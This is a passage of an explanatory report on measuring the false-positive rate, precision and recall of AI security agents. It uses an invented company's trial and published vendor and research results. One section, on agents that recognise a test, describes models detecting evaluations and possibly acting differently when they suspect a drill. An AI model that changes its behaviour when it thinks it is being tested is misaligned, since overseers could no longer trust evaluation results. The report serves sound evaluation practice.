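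Suppose the invented company's 244 flagged alerts came from 61 causes, with four alerts each, and the agent was always right or wrong about all four together. The company would then have 61 independent cases, and the interval for precision would widen from 14–24% to about 11–30%. Real groups are rarely so uniform, and statisticians estimate the effect from how similar the results within each group are. Miller did this for three language-model benchmarks and found standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large as those from the simple formula. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of independent cases to a ninth. Running the agent five times on each of 60 alerts would not give the company 300 server cases either, because the five runs share one alert and one set of logs.

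The measured false-positive rate also depends on when the trial runs. Accountants run unusual reports at the end of a month, engineers move large amounts of data during maintenance, and a software release can make hundreds of computers behave in a new way on the same afternoon. Harmless work looks most like an attack at these times, so a trial that misses them will underestimate the rate. Wrongly isolating a computer is often most disruptive at these times too.

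The hypothetical company's trial, from 1 to 30 March, includes the February accounting close and one round of Microsoft's monthly updates, but it ends a day before the quarter does. The company can wait to let the agent take remediation actions on finance computers until the agent has run through a quarter-end in detection-only mode. It should also check that the 30 days include at least one maintenance window and one release of its own software.

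During the measurement period, the agent has to judge every alert that arrives. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 medical meta-analyses in which studies overestimated accuracy by 50% when they didn't enroll patients consecutively. The university's analysts chose which tickets to give their agent, so its results may not apply to the tickets they kept.

### Tuning the agent and restarting the count

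Some of the mistakes reviewers find will be easy to fix. Suppose one backup program caused 80 of the 199 false positives, and the team adds an instruction to recognise it. If the team rescores the same alerts without those 80, precision rises from 18.4% to 45 / 164, or 27.4%. Part of that gain is real, because the backup program will run again in April. But new programs that no instruction covers will also run in April, and the new instruction might make the agent ignore an attacker who copies data in the same way. Measuring the corrected agent's performance therefore requires alerts that played no part in the correction.

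If a team tries twenty confidence cut-offs on the March data and keeps the best one, that cut-off's result will be partly due to luck. Pavlou and colleagues note that choosing a cut-off after seeing the results can overstate a test's performance, especially in small studies. The company could instead choose the cut-off using the February replay cases and then keep it fixed.

Any change to the agent restarts the count, so the team has a reason to leave a known fault in place. A correction on 20 March, for example, would discard 19 days of results. A tuning period before the trial removes most of this temptation. The team can list faults that turn up later and correct them together before starting a new count. The university researchers wanted their agent to change as analysts used it, which is a sensible way to build a tool people like. However, no single error rate could describe their 108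 tickets, because they include 38 under the original instructions, 15 under a revised version and 55 under instructions that analysts wrote themselves.

A new model version restarts the count, even if the vendor presents it as an improvement, because it may well be better on average but worse at the one kind of alert that leads to server isolations. A quick comparison won't reliably show which version is better. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models. The company can compare versions with the paired test it used in February.

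Vendors may also change a model without notice. The example company can ask for a fixed version during the trial and replay the same 100 adjudicated alerts every week to check whether the results change. It should run that set several times before 1 March to learn how much the results vary when the model stays the same. If the model changes on 16 March, the company can add alerts from the first half of the month to the replay set, but it has to restart the count of 300 clean cases from zero.

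## Finding the attacks the agent missed

The invented company's reviewers judged all 244 alerts that the agent flagged, which is enough to calculate precision. Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on the 9,756 alerts that the agent didn't flag, five of which were real attacks. The flagged alerts consisted of 45 attacks and 199 harmless alerts. Reviewers who checked only these might have concluded that recall and the false-positive rate were both 100%, but those figures would be meaningless because the agent had flagged every alert in the sample.

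Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. Pavlou and colleagues point out that checking only the positive results makes a test look better at finding disease than it is, and worse at recognising healthy people.

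A trial with this bias favors an agent that flags too little. Suppose another agent flagged only the 20 most obvious of the 50 attacks. Its precision would be 100%, compared with 18.4% for the company's agent, but it would miss 30 attacks instead of 5. Real agents can behave like this. One approach that Tsegai and colleagues tested investigated each alert three times and took a majority vote. It kept precision high and sent analysts only 8.5% of the alerts, but it dismissed 54.2% of the attacks.

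Red agents can have the same fault. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on program files with known numbers of flaws. In C files, every flaw reported by one older model, Qwen2.5-32B, was real, but the model found 70% of the flaws when each file had one and only 15% when each file had nine. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this tendency "count bias" in *MultiVulnBench*. A buyer who checked only whether the reported flaws were real would not notice the drop.

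The company's trial plan has this weakness too. It counts missed attacks against the agent but sets no minimum for recall, so an agent that flags too few alerts could still pass. If the analysts keep reading every unflagged alert, a missed attack leaves the company no worse off than before it had the agent, but if they gradually stop, nobody will look at the attack.

### Checking alerts that the agent passed over

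Reviewers can look for missed attacks in a random sample of the unflagged alerts, but the sample must be large because missed attacks are rare. If reviewers check 500 of the 9,756 alerts, each missed attack has a 94.9% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of finding none of the five is about 0.949⁵, or 77%. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 500 is still compatible with missing up to 0.6% of the unflagged alerts, or about 58 attacks, which is more than the 50 real attacks in the whole month. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, reviewers would have to check about 4,400 alerts, which would take more than 700 hours at ten minutes each.

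Scaling up from the sample doesn't help much. Each of the 500 alerts stands for about 19.5 unflagged ones, so if the reviewers find no attacks, they estimate recall at 100%. If they find one, they estimate 45 / 64.5, or 70%, and if they find two, 54%. No result is close to the true figure of 90%. This is why the standard corrections were inadequate in the prostate paper's simulations when a test had few false negatives.

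Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random checks needed to estimate recall grows as real cases get rarer, and that halving the base rate doubles the number. By their formula, the company would need to check about 28,000 randomly drawn alerts, nearly three months' supply, to estimate a recall of 90% to within five percentage points. They recommend checking the more informative cases more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

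For the company, those are the unflagged alerts that look most suspicious, which might include alerts on important servers, alerts that another tool rated as serious, and alerts that the agent nearly flagged. Tsegai and colleagues found that an investigation whose searches returned no records is another warning sign. One type of agent dismissed 98.6% of attacks in such cases, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The agents often closed an alert because of an empty result, when it might only have meant that they had searched for the wrong thing.

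Suppose the company puts 756 alerts in the suspicious group, and four of the five missed attacks are among them. Reviewers still check 500 alerts, but now 378 come from the suspicious group and 122 from the other 9,000. Their chance of finding at least one missed attack rises from 23% to 94%. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, they count each one found in the suspicious group twice, because they checked half of that group, and each one found among the rest about 74 times.

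Weighting the sample makes missed attacks easier to find but harder to rule out. If the 122 ordinary-looking alerts contain no attacks, the 9,000 they were drawn from could still contain up to about 220 by the 3/n rule. The attacks the agent most confidently dismissed are likely to be among those 9,000.

Reviewers also have to choose alerts at random within each group. According to *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), a paper on patient records, most corrections for this bias assume that real cases are no more likely to be checked than harmless ones with the same recorded features. An experienced analyst who picks alerts by instinct will break that assumption, because they will pick real attacks more often than harmless alerts that look the same in the records.

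The agent's verdict has to stay hidden from reviewers here as well, and telling them that an alert came from the unflagged pile reveals it. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe" as when they had no such hint.

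### Estimating the total from two detectors

A second detector can reveal attacks that the agent missed, and the overlap between their findings can give an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

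Suppose an older scoring tool also judged the company's 10,000 alerts, and reviewers confirmed that 30 of the alerts it flagged were attacks. The agent had flagged 27 of those 30, or 90%. If the agent catches 90% of all attacks, its 45 must come from a total of

45 × 30 / 27 = 50.

Together the two detectors found 45 + 30 − 27 = 48 attacks, so both missed an estimated two. With small numbers, statisticians prefer Douglas Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives (46 × 31 / 28) − 1, or 49.9 attacks in total. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used Chapman's version to estimate how many infections went unreported.

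The method assumes that the agent is as likely to catch an attack the tool missed as one the tool found. This assumption often fails because detectors tend to catch the same noisy attacks and miss the same quiet ones. Suppose that, for this reason, the agent had flagged all 30 attacks the tool found. The estimate would then be 45 × 30 / 30 = 45, which leaves out the five missed attacks and wrongly implies that the agent caught everything.

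This error can be large. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when their logs were incomplete. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions with more than 300 actions per run and simultaneously interrupted the programs that delivered two of the logs. The estimate from those two logs fell short by 54 actions on average, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, yet nothing in the output indicated a problem.

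Theodoro then compared the logs with the state of the system at the end of the run, which is a different kind of record. It omitted actions the agent had later undone, but an interruption to the logs didn't affect it. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop running the experiment. Even if all of those count as failures, the interval contained the true number in about 90% of runs.

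The company should therefore choose a second source that fails for different reasons from the agent. Another AI agent is a poor choice, particularly one built on the same model. Tsegai and colleagues tested five approaches, all using GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts, given their individual miss rates.

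Reports from people, such as a call to the help desk or a bank's question about a strange payment, are more promising. But they aren't independent of the agent if analysts open most incident tickets after reading its findings. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in hospitals, where the staff who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report it to other registers. It recommends using at least three sources, because with only two, you can't tell how far they depend on each other.

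Later incident reports also take time to arrive. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, so for the other 74 the researchers relied on whether a clot was found later. An intruder may stay hidden longer than a clot. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that a red team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, broke into another federal agency and stayed on its network for five months before telling the defenders. The company can't wait that long to decide, so it should revise its estimate of recall whenever an old attack is discovered.

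### Replaying past intrusions

The company can also test the agent on logs of intrusions that have already been investigated. The company knows the right answer for each and can repeat the test whenever it changes the model. But these logs cover only intrusions that somebody noticed, so they won't include any kind of attack that the company has always missed.

The archive is also likely to be small. An agent that catches all ten of a company's past intrusions could still have a miss rate of up to 26%. If the team tuned the agent on the same ten cases, the result is even weaker evidence that it will catch new ones. Wu's observer, for example, caught all six known failures but none of the four new ones. Well-documented public intrusions have a similar weakness, since the investigators' reports may be in the model's training data.

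### Seeding attacks

A tester might seed an attack by renaming thousands of copied files, logging in to a test account from an unusual country, or sending dummy customer records to an outside server. The company knows each one should produce a report, so it can tell which ones the agent missed without searching thousands of alerts.

Suppose the company seeds attacks at random times throughout March. If 60 of them raise alerts and the agent reports 54 of those, its recall on seeded attacks is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 96%. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the random check, which couldn't exclude a recall of 44%, and it takes far less of the reviewers' time.

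The 90% applies only to attacks like the seeded ones. Suppose 40 of the 60 imitated crude ransomware and the agent reported all of them, while 20 imitated slow data theft and it reported 14. Recall would have been 85% with equal numbers of each type, and 70% against an intruder who only steals data slowly. Because the company chooses the mix, it should publish the result for each type and base the types on attacks it fears. Real attackers will also look for methods that nobody thought to seed.

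Seeded alerts don't belong among the 10,000. If they were included, the 54 that the agent reported would raise precision from 18.4% to 33.2% (99 / 298) only because there were more attacks to find.

Testers need to record the time, target and author of every seeded attack in a register. Without one, analysts could dismiss a real attack as part of the test. After CISA's exercise at the federal agency, CISA and the agency's defenders separated the red team's activity from other events, because CISA thought any unexplained activity might come from a real intruder. Testers also need to remove whatever they planted. In another exercise, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the red team got in through a web shell, a hidden page for running commands on a server, that an earlier security assessment had left behind.

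### Agents that recognise a test

Seeded attacks can make measured recall too high or too low if the agent recognises them. The agent might investigate more carefully because it suspects a test, or dismiss the attack because a test needs no response. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each commercial model family examined, the newest model did best.

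A model can recognise a test when asked without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Test recognition may therefore be a small problem for security agents, but the company can reduce it with little effort.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes models that remember a well-known test from models that infer from context that they are being tested. To keep an agent from recognizing a known test, testers can change the file names and commands that come with public attack kits. To keep it from inferring a test from context, they can use ordinary computers and accounts that look like real employees'. They should also keep the register of test attacks somewhere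 the agent can't read. If the tests were listed in the calendar of planned changes, an agent that checks the calendar would find them.

Afterwards, reviewers can search the agent's records for remarks such as "this appears to be a drill" and compare recall with and without those cases. Finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that the agent did not suspect a test, since models may recognise one without mentioning it, as Li and colleagues note. An agent that suspects a drill should still report the activity, because a real intruder could name a malicious program "redteam-test".

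### Attacks that never create an alert

The recall figures so far leave out attacks that raised no alert, because the company's agent only judges alerts. Suppose the testers actually seeded 80 attacks in March, and 20 of them raised no alert. The agent's recall on alerts is still 54 / 60, or 90%, but the company learned of only 54 of the 80 attacks, or 67.5%. A better agent wouldn't have caught the 20 attacks that raised no alert. To detect those, the company would need more logs or new detection rules.

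Wu reviewed 24 past incidents in the system that the observer monitored and found an even larger gap. Sixteen had left nothing in the text that the observer reads, so better judgment could not have caught them. In the federal exercise, CISA (2024) found that the agency didn't collect or analyse its logs effectively, and that its "known-bad" approach, which looks for traces of attacks already seen elsewhere, made other techniques harder to detect.

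Testers can measure this gap only if they run the imitation attack on a real computer. Inserting a ready-made alert into the agent's queue is easier, but it skips the steps where these 20 attacks were missed. For each seeded attack the agent doesn't report, the company should find out whether the computer logged it, whether a rule raised an alert, and whether the agent received that alert. People can also search the logs for signs of intrusion that no rule covers.

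### Reading a quiet month

In August 2026, CISA described two exercises in which its red team used the same methods against two organisations at the same time. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation took the affected computers off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The red team read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. The second organisation would have looked safer than the first if judged only by its incident records.

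An agent's silence can be weak evidence that it is missing attacks, although Wu treated the observer's quiet window as an absence of evidence. Suppose a small firm faces one attack a month on average. An agent with 90% recall would report nothing in about 41% of months, and an agent with 10% recall would report nothing in about 90%. If the firm initially thought its agent was equally likely to be either one, a silent month should lower its confidence that it has the better agent from 50% to 31%. At the invented company, which had 50 attacks in March, a silent month would almost certainly mean that the agent had stopped working.

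Seeded attacks help the company interpret a month in which the agent reports no real attacks. If the agent reports 54 of 60 seeded attacks that month, the company knows that the agent was receiving alerts and could recognise attacks of those types. Even if its recall were 80%, the bottom of the interval, the agent would have a 4% chance (0.2²) of missing two independent attacks of those types. The company could then be fairly confident that it had faced at most one such attack that raised an alert, but it would have learned nothing about the types it didn't seed.

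## Error rates reported for AI security agents

Published error rates depend heavily on which cases people chose and who decided which of them were real attacks. The invented company's agent had a precision of 18.4% and caught 90% of the attacks that raised alerts. An agent that a vendor advertises as 98% accurate, or one that researchers report has 91% precision, could still do worse on the same alerts.

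### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees of large companies report suspicious emails to the security team, and most of those emails are harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the agent for Microsoft with 167 outside security analysts, who each judged 25 emails. Bono randomly assigned 52 analysts to work without the agent, 56 to see its verdicts and reasons, and 59 to receive the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first. The last group did not know that an AI had sorted the emails.

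The emails were a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 of them malicious, and the agent judged all 93 correctly. With only 11 malicious emails, its miss rate could still be as high as 24%. Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples are a better guide to the agent's accuracy. Bono mentions in passing that its precision and recall were each about 80% in those measurements.

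Because the agent had made no mistakes on these emails, Bono inserted some wrong verdicts with plausible explanations. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups misclassified it about equally often. Analysts apparently trusted the agent when it cleared an email but checked its verdict when it flagged one.

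Bono concludes that having analysts reread emails the agent has cleared is of little use. Microsoft's product already closes those emails without review. At 80% recall, that means closing one in five malicious emails. The same result supports the invented company's decision to hide the agent's verdict from its reviewers.

Analysts who had the agent's verdicts and read only the emails it flagged would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. With an 80% accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the figure fell to 3.1. Microsoft's launch announcement shortened the first result to "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", which can't be right because analysts without the agent had already caught 79% of the malicious emails.

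### Agreement with analysts

The security vendor CrowdStrike advertises "98% triage accuracy" for its agent, Charlotte AI. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of the agent's decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's analysts. In an earlier announcement, CrowdStrike more accurately called the figure an agreement rate and said the agent had learned from millions of real triage decisions. Such training can raise the agreement rate by teaching the agent to repeat the analysts' mistakes.

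The figure also combines attacks with harmless cases. The invented company's agent classifies 98.0% of its alerts correctly too, yet four in five of its isolations would affect a healthy computer. CrowdStrike's agent may be far better, but a buyer can't tell without separate figures for attacks and harmless detections.

Banstola and colleagues tested a read-only agent at a university, where its verdict matched the analyst's on 67% of 108 tickets. Most of the mismatches were tickets that the agent marked uncertain and an analyst then closed as benign. When tickets that either the agent or the analyst left uncertain are excluded, agreement rises to 90% (60 of 67 tickets).

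### Tests with known answers

Researchers who stage attacks don't have to rely on analysts' opinions. For *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services used real cloud accounts to recreate 129 patterns from past incidents, then varied them to make 794 cases. Of these, 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activities that looked suspicious, such as an owner deliberately making a storage folder public. Five security engineers labelled the cases.

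Amazon's agent missed 14 attacks and wrongly flagged 85 harmless cases, for a recall of 97.1% and a false-positive rate of 26.6%. The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies about 100 false alarms, which would make the false-positive rate 31%. Precision on this set was 84%, because most of the cases were attacks. At the same recall and 26.6% false-positive rate, the agent would catch about 49 of the invented company's 50 attacks and wrongly flag about 2,650 of its 9,950 harmless alerts, for a precision of 1.8%. Actual precision would probably be higher, since ordinary alerts should be easier to dismiss than cases built to look like attacks.

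Begimher and colleagues say that human analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts. Those figures come from security teams' daily work under time pressure, not from the 794 cases given to the agent, so they don't show that the agent outperformed human analysts.

Tsegai and colleagues found that five common agent designs each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts in their test. They built a system, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts and wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, for a precision of 94.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. At the invented company's base rate, AIDA's precision would be about 29%.

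AIDA's recall of 96.9% mostly measures how well it recognises an outsider probing a website. Two kinds of web scanning produced 220 of the attack alerts, and AIDA caught 217 of them. The other five alerts came from three scans of other services and two attempts to gain administrator rights, and AIDA caught only one. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but the 96.9% is a poor guide for a company worried about intruders who are already inside its network.

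In a second recorded scenario, where only 20 of 337 alerts were attacks, AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. When Tsegai and colleagues ran the same design on 300 alerts with five freely downloadable models, recall ranged from 9% to 100% and precision from 10% to 98%, depending on the model. A published error rate for one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will perform with another.

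### Why precision changes with the dataset

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) shows how quickly precision can fall as attacks become rarer. On a set of 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged all the attacks and four harmless alerts, for a precision of 93%. On a second set, of five attacks and 30 harmless alerts, it flagged four attacks and three harmless alerts. Its precision fell to 57%, although its false-positive rate rose only from 8% to 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.7%, which would mean a precision of about 12% at the invented company.

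*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) reported a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 for a system in which a program trained by trial and error on a map of logins between computers chooses each investigative step and gives the verdict. Language models then explain the recommendation to an analyst and check that it cites enough evidence. These figures measure the trained program's performance, so they aren't evidence that a language model can triage alerts this well.

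The data are also old, since Los Alamos National Laboratory released them in 2015. They cover 58 days of activity by 12,425 users, including attacks by a red team, most of which used stolen credentials. Vallabhaneni and colleagues held back the last eight days for testing and averaged the results of five training runs. They don't report how many attacks or harmless cases those eight days contained, so readers can't calculate the false-positive rate.

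If half of the test cases were attacks, a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 would imply a false-positive rate of 8.6%, and precision at the invented company would be about 5%. If one test case in ten was an attack, the false-positive rate would be about 1%, and precision at the company would be 31%. The published precision of 0.91 is consistent with both scenarios. Even if the full counts were available, the company would have to assume that its harmless logins resemble those at a national laboratory more than a decade ago.

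### One detector on a benchmark and in production

Uber has published results for its detector, ADR, both on a benchmark and in daily use. ADR monitors the AI coding agents that Uber's employees run, looking for leaked passwords and for attackers who hijack an agent. One model screens each session, and a second investigates those the first marks as suspicious. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 302 prepared tasks, in which the detector found 28 of the 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%.

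In production, Uber's analysts labelled 49% of the system's alerts false positives. They judged 34% to be real problems, most often exposed credentials. The remaining 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mainly by Uber's own security testers. Precision was therefore 34%, or 51% if detections of harmless activity count as correct. Li and colleagues point out that many of the false positives were complicated sessions referred as a precaution, but analysts still had to read them.

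The benchmark and production results are compatible, because a detector that flags none of 260 harmless tasks could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.1%. At Uber, where employees run more than 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce over 100 false alarms daily. Production recall is unknown because the analysts labelled only the sessions that the detector sent them.

### Agents that look for flaws in software

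Developers of agents that search programs for flaws report precision, the share of findings that turn out to be real, rather than a false-positive rate. The false-positive rate has no clear denominator because nobody can count all the harmless pieces of code an agent might have flagged. Measuring recall requires programs whose flaws are already known.

The largest set of checked findings comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The 90.6% rate is relevant to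 deciding whether a report is worth reading, and the 62.4% rate to deciding whether to interrupt engineers at night.

Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings to prove real and serious. That estimate assumes the unreviewed findings resemble those already assessed, which would be wrong if reviewers had started with the most convincing ones. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic hasn't released the details and that almost none of the flaws have been patched.

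The security company VulnCheck calculated that five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached an open-source maintainer. Anthropic says independent human review is the step that limits the pace. This review spares maintainers many false reports, but it also leaves most of the flaws found unfixed. If the 90.6% rate of valid findings held for all 6,202 serious findings, reviewers would still have to disprove about 580 of them.

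Other published results count only successes and omit the total number of reports, which is needed to calculate an error rate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Cloudflare found about 2,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high or critical in severity. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* adds that Cloudflare's false-positive rate was better than that of human testers, but gives neither rate. Fierce Network's *AI agents expose 5G core security risks for telecom operators* reports that iFinder, a system from Nanyang Technological University, found 84 previously unknown flaws in mobile-network software.

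Microsoft reports that the technology behind Perception scores about 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in real software. UNU warns that an agent's success at reproducing flaws doesn't show whether it avoids false positives or can safely repair a live system.

### Proof by planted markers

Dolan-Gavitt attributes false reports of flaws to the low base rate of real flaws. Letting an agent run commands to confirm its findings doesn't solve the problem. One agent wrongly concluded that it had stolen a server's password file, when a misplaced quotation mark had caused it to read the file on its own machine.

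Dolan-Gavitt catches this mistake by planting a random string, or marker. Depending on the type of flaw, the string might go in a file outside the website's public folders, in the database, or on a web server inside the private network. The agent attacks from outside and submits whatever it finds, and an ordinary program compares the submission with the planted string. The agent can't guess the string, and the password file from its own machine doesn't contain it, so only a working attack passes.

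Testers can't plant anything on a website they don't control, so the agent has to supply evidence that a program can check. To prove that it can slip commands into a database, the agent provides two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. The program sends both and times the replies. Such checks are easier to cheat. One agent passed a check for malicious scripts on a website by submitting a web address that was itself a script.

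XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt's company, planted markers in applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and attacked each one 100 times for every type of flaw. By the 2025 talk, it had reported 174 flaws, and about 650 more issues were waiting for someone to find the right maintainer. The talk gives no measured precision, despite "zero false positives" in its title. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that requiring stricter proof means missing more real flaws. A program that accepts any request returning a password file as proof will pass some false reports, while one that demands a script able to fetch any file by name will reject a real flaw that exposes only one file.

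Planted markers work best for flaws that reveal secrets. A flaw that lets an attacker crash a server or change the price of an order may reveal nothing, so there may be no marker to retrieve. Faulty access rules are also hard to check automatically. If a customer can open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address, a program can identify this as a flaw only if it has the rules for who may see which invoice. A person who knows the rules can plant a marker in another user's private data. XBOW used this method to find a way around the access controls of Redmine, a project-management tool. Triage agents can seldom use this kind of proof, because whether an unusual login is an attack often depends on who was using the account.

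### Comparing the results

The table lists the results that come closest to measuring precision, false-positive rate or recall. It leaves out CrowdStrike's 98% figure, which measures agreement, and the CyberGym score, which measures success at a different task.

| Task | Data | Denominator | Precision or false-positive rate | Recall | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing triage** | Emails reported at Microsoft | 11 malicious, 82 harmless | Precision 100% | 100% | Bono for Microsoft, with expert graders |
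| **Phishing triage** | Large internal samples | Not given | Precision about 80% | About 80% | Microsoft |
| **Cloud alerts** | Staged incidents | 475 attacks, 319 harmless | Precision 84%; false-positive rate 26.6% | 97.1% | Begimher and colleagues, who built the agent |
| **Alert triage (AIDA)** | Recorded attack scenario | 225 attacks, 1,022 harmless | Precision 94.8%; false-positive rate 1.2% | 96.9% | Tsegai and colleagues, who built the agent |
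| **Alert triage (GPT-5)** | Public dataset | 50 attacks, 50 harmless | False-positive rate 0% | 96% | *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* |
| **Login attacks** | Los Alamos data from 2015 | Not given | Precision 91% | 87% | Vallabhaneni and colleagues, who built the system |
| **Monitoring coding agents** | Prepared tasks | 42 attacks, 260 harmless | Precision 100%; false-positive rate 0% | 67% | Li and colleagues at Uber, who built the detector |
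| **Monitoring coding agents** | Live alerts at Uber | Number of alerts not given | Precision 34% | Unknown | Uber's analysts |
| **Finding software flaws** | Open-source projects | 1,752 serious findings | Precision 90.6% | Unknown | Mostly six outside firms, for Anthropic |

The precision figures can't be used to rank these agents because the base rates differ so much. The false-positive rates are only somewhat easier to compare, because the harmless alerts differed too. Of AIDA's 1,022 harmless alerts, 433 were successful logins to a mail server, while Amazon's engineers designed their harmless cases to look like attacks. AIDA's false-positive rate was 1.2% and that of Amazon's agent was 26.6%, but the two might do equally well on the same alerts. Recall depends just as much on the choice of attacks, and Anthropic's figure counts flaws in code, which can't be converted into alerts. Most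 of the figures also come from organisations that built or sell the agent.

None of these studies followed one agent from detection-only operation into live remediation and measured its errors in both. Wu's observer moved from shadow mode to enforcing mode, but it wasn't a security agent and gave no verdicts in either observation window. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a telecom company's agents that can carry out some containment actions without a person's approval. It reports that detection and response times fell by about 40% and that the agents wrote more than 80 detection rules, but it gives no measured precision, false-positive rate or recall. A sample message between two of the agents sets a target of at most 0.5% for a new rule's false-positive rate.

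Uber came closest to moving from detection to action. After ADR found hundreds of exposed credentials, Uber decided to block such leaks, but it used a simple filter that recognises the text patterns of passwords and keys instead of the agent. Of the filter's 212 detections, 206 (97.2%) were correct.

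## What a detection-only period cannot show about acting

A detection-only trial tests how well an agent judges events. Whether a remediation action helps also depends on how it affects the company's systems, which a trial without actions can't show. In March, reviewers at the invented company confirmed that 9 of the 40 servers its agent had proposed isolating were under attack. They couldn't tell what would have stopped working if the agent had isolated those nine.

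The break-even formula leaves out this cost too. It counts the loss from isolating a healthy server, C, but assumes that isolating a compromised one does no harm of its own. An analyst might move the server's work to another machine before disconnecting it, while an agent that acts at once would interrupt that work. Let D be the loss from this extra interruption. Each correct isolation then gains B − D instead of B, so acting at once pays on average when

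p(B − D) > (1 − p)C,

which gives

p > C / (B − D + C).

At the company's assumed costs for servers, a D of $2,000 raises the break-even precision from 80% to 87%. If D is $5,000, it reaches 100%, so even an agent that was never wrong would gain nothing by acting at once. The break-even precision for laptops is much less sensitive to D, because few people other than the user depend on a laptop. A D of $200 raises it only from 3.8% to 4.0%.

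The trial measures precision and helps estimate B, but provides no evidence about C or D. Published tests often have the same gap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and IT systems, found that evaluations still don't simulate the consequences of actions or penalize unsafe actions that follow a correct diagnosis.

### Services that depend on the target

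Suppose an intruder takes over a server that stores scanned invoices. The server also checks logins for the warehouse's barcode scanners, a job somebody gave it years ago and never documented. Isolating the server would stop the intruder, but it would also halt the warehouse. Reviewers in a detection-only trial would mark the agent's proposal to isolate the server as correct, because the intruder was real.

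Software patches pose the same problem. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, says that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, but not the systems the patch will affect.

Disconnecting a server has the same effects whoever does it, so the company can test those effects without the agent. An engineer can isolate the invoice server during a quiet hour, with the command the agent would use, and watch what fails. A monthly payroll job probably won't run in that hour, so the company should also list every machine that contacted the server in the past quarter, which takes only read access.

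### Changes between the finding and the action

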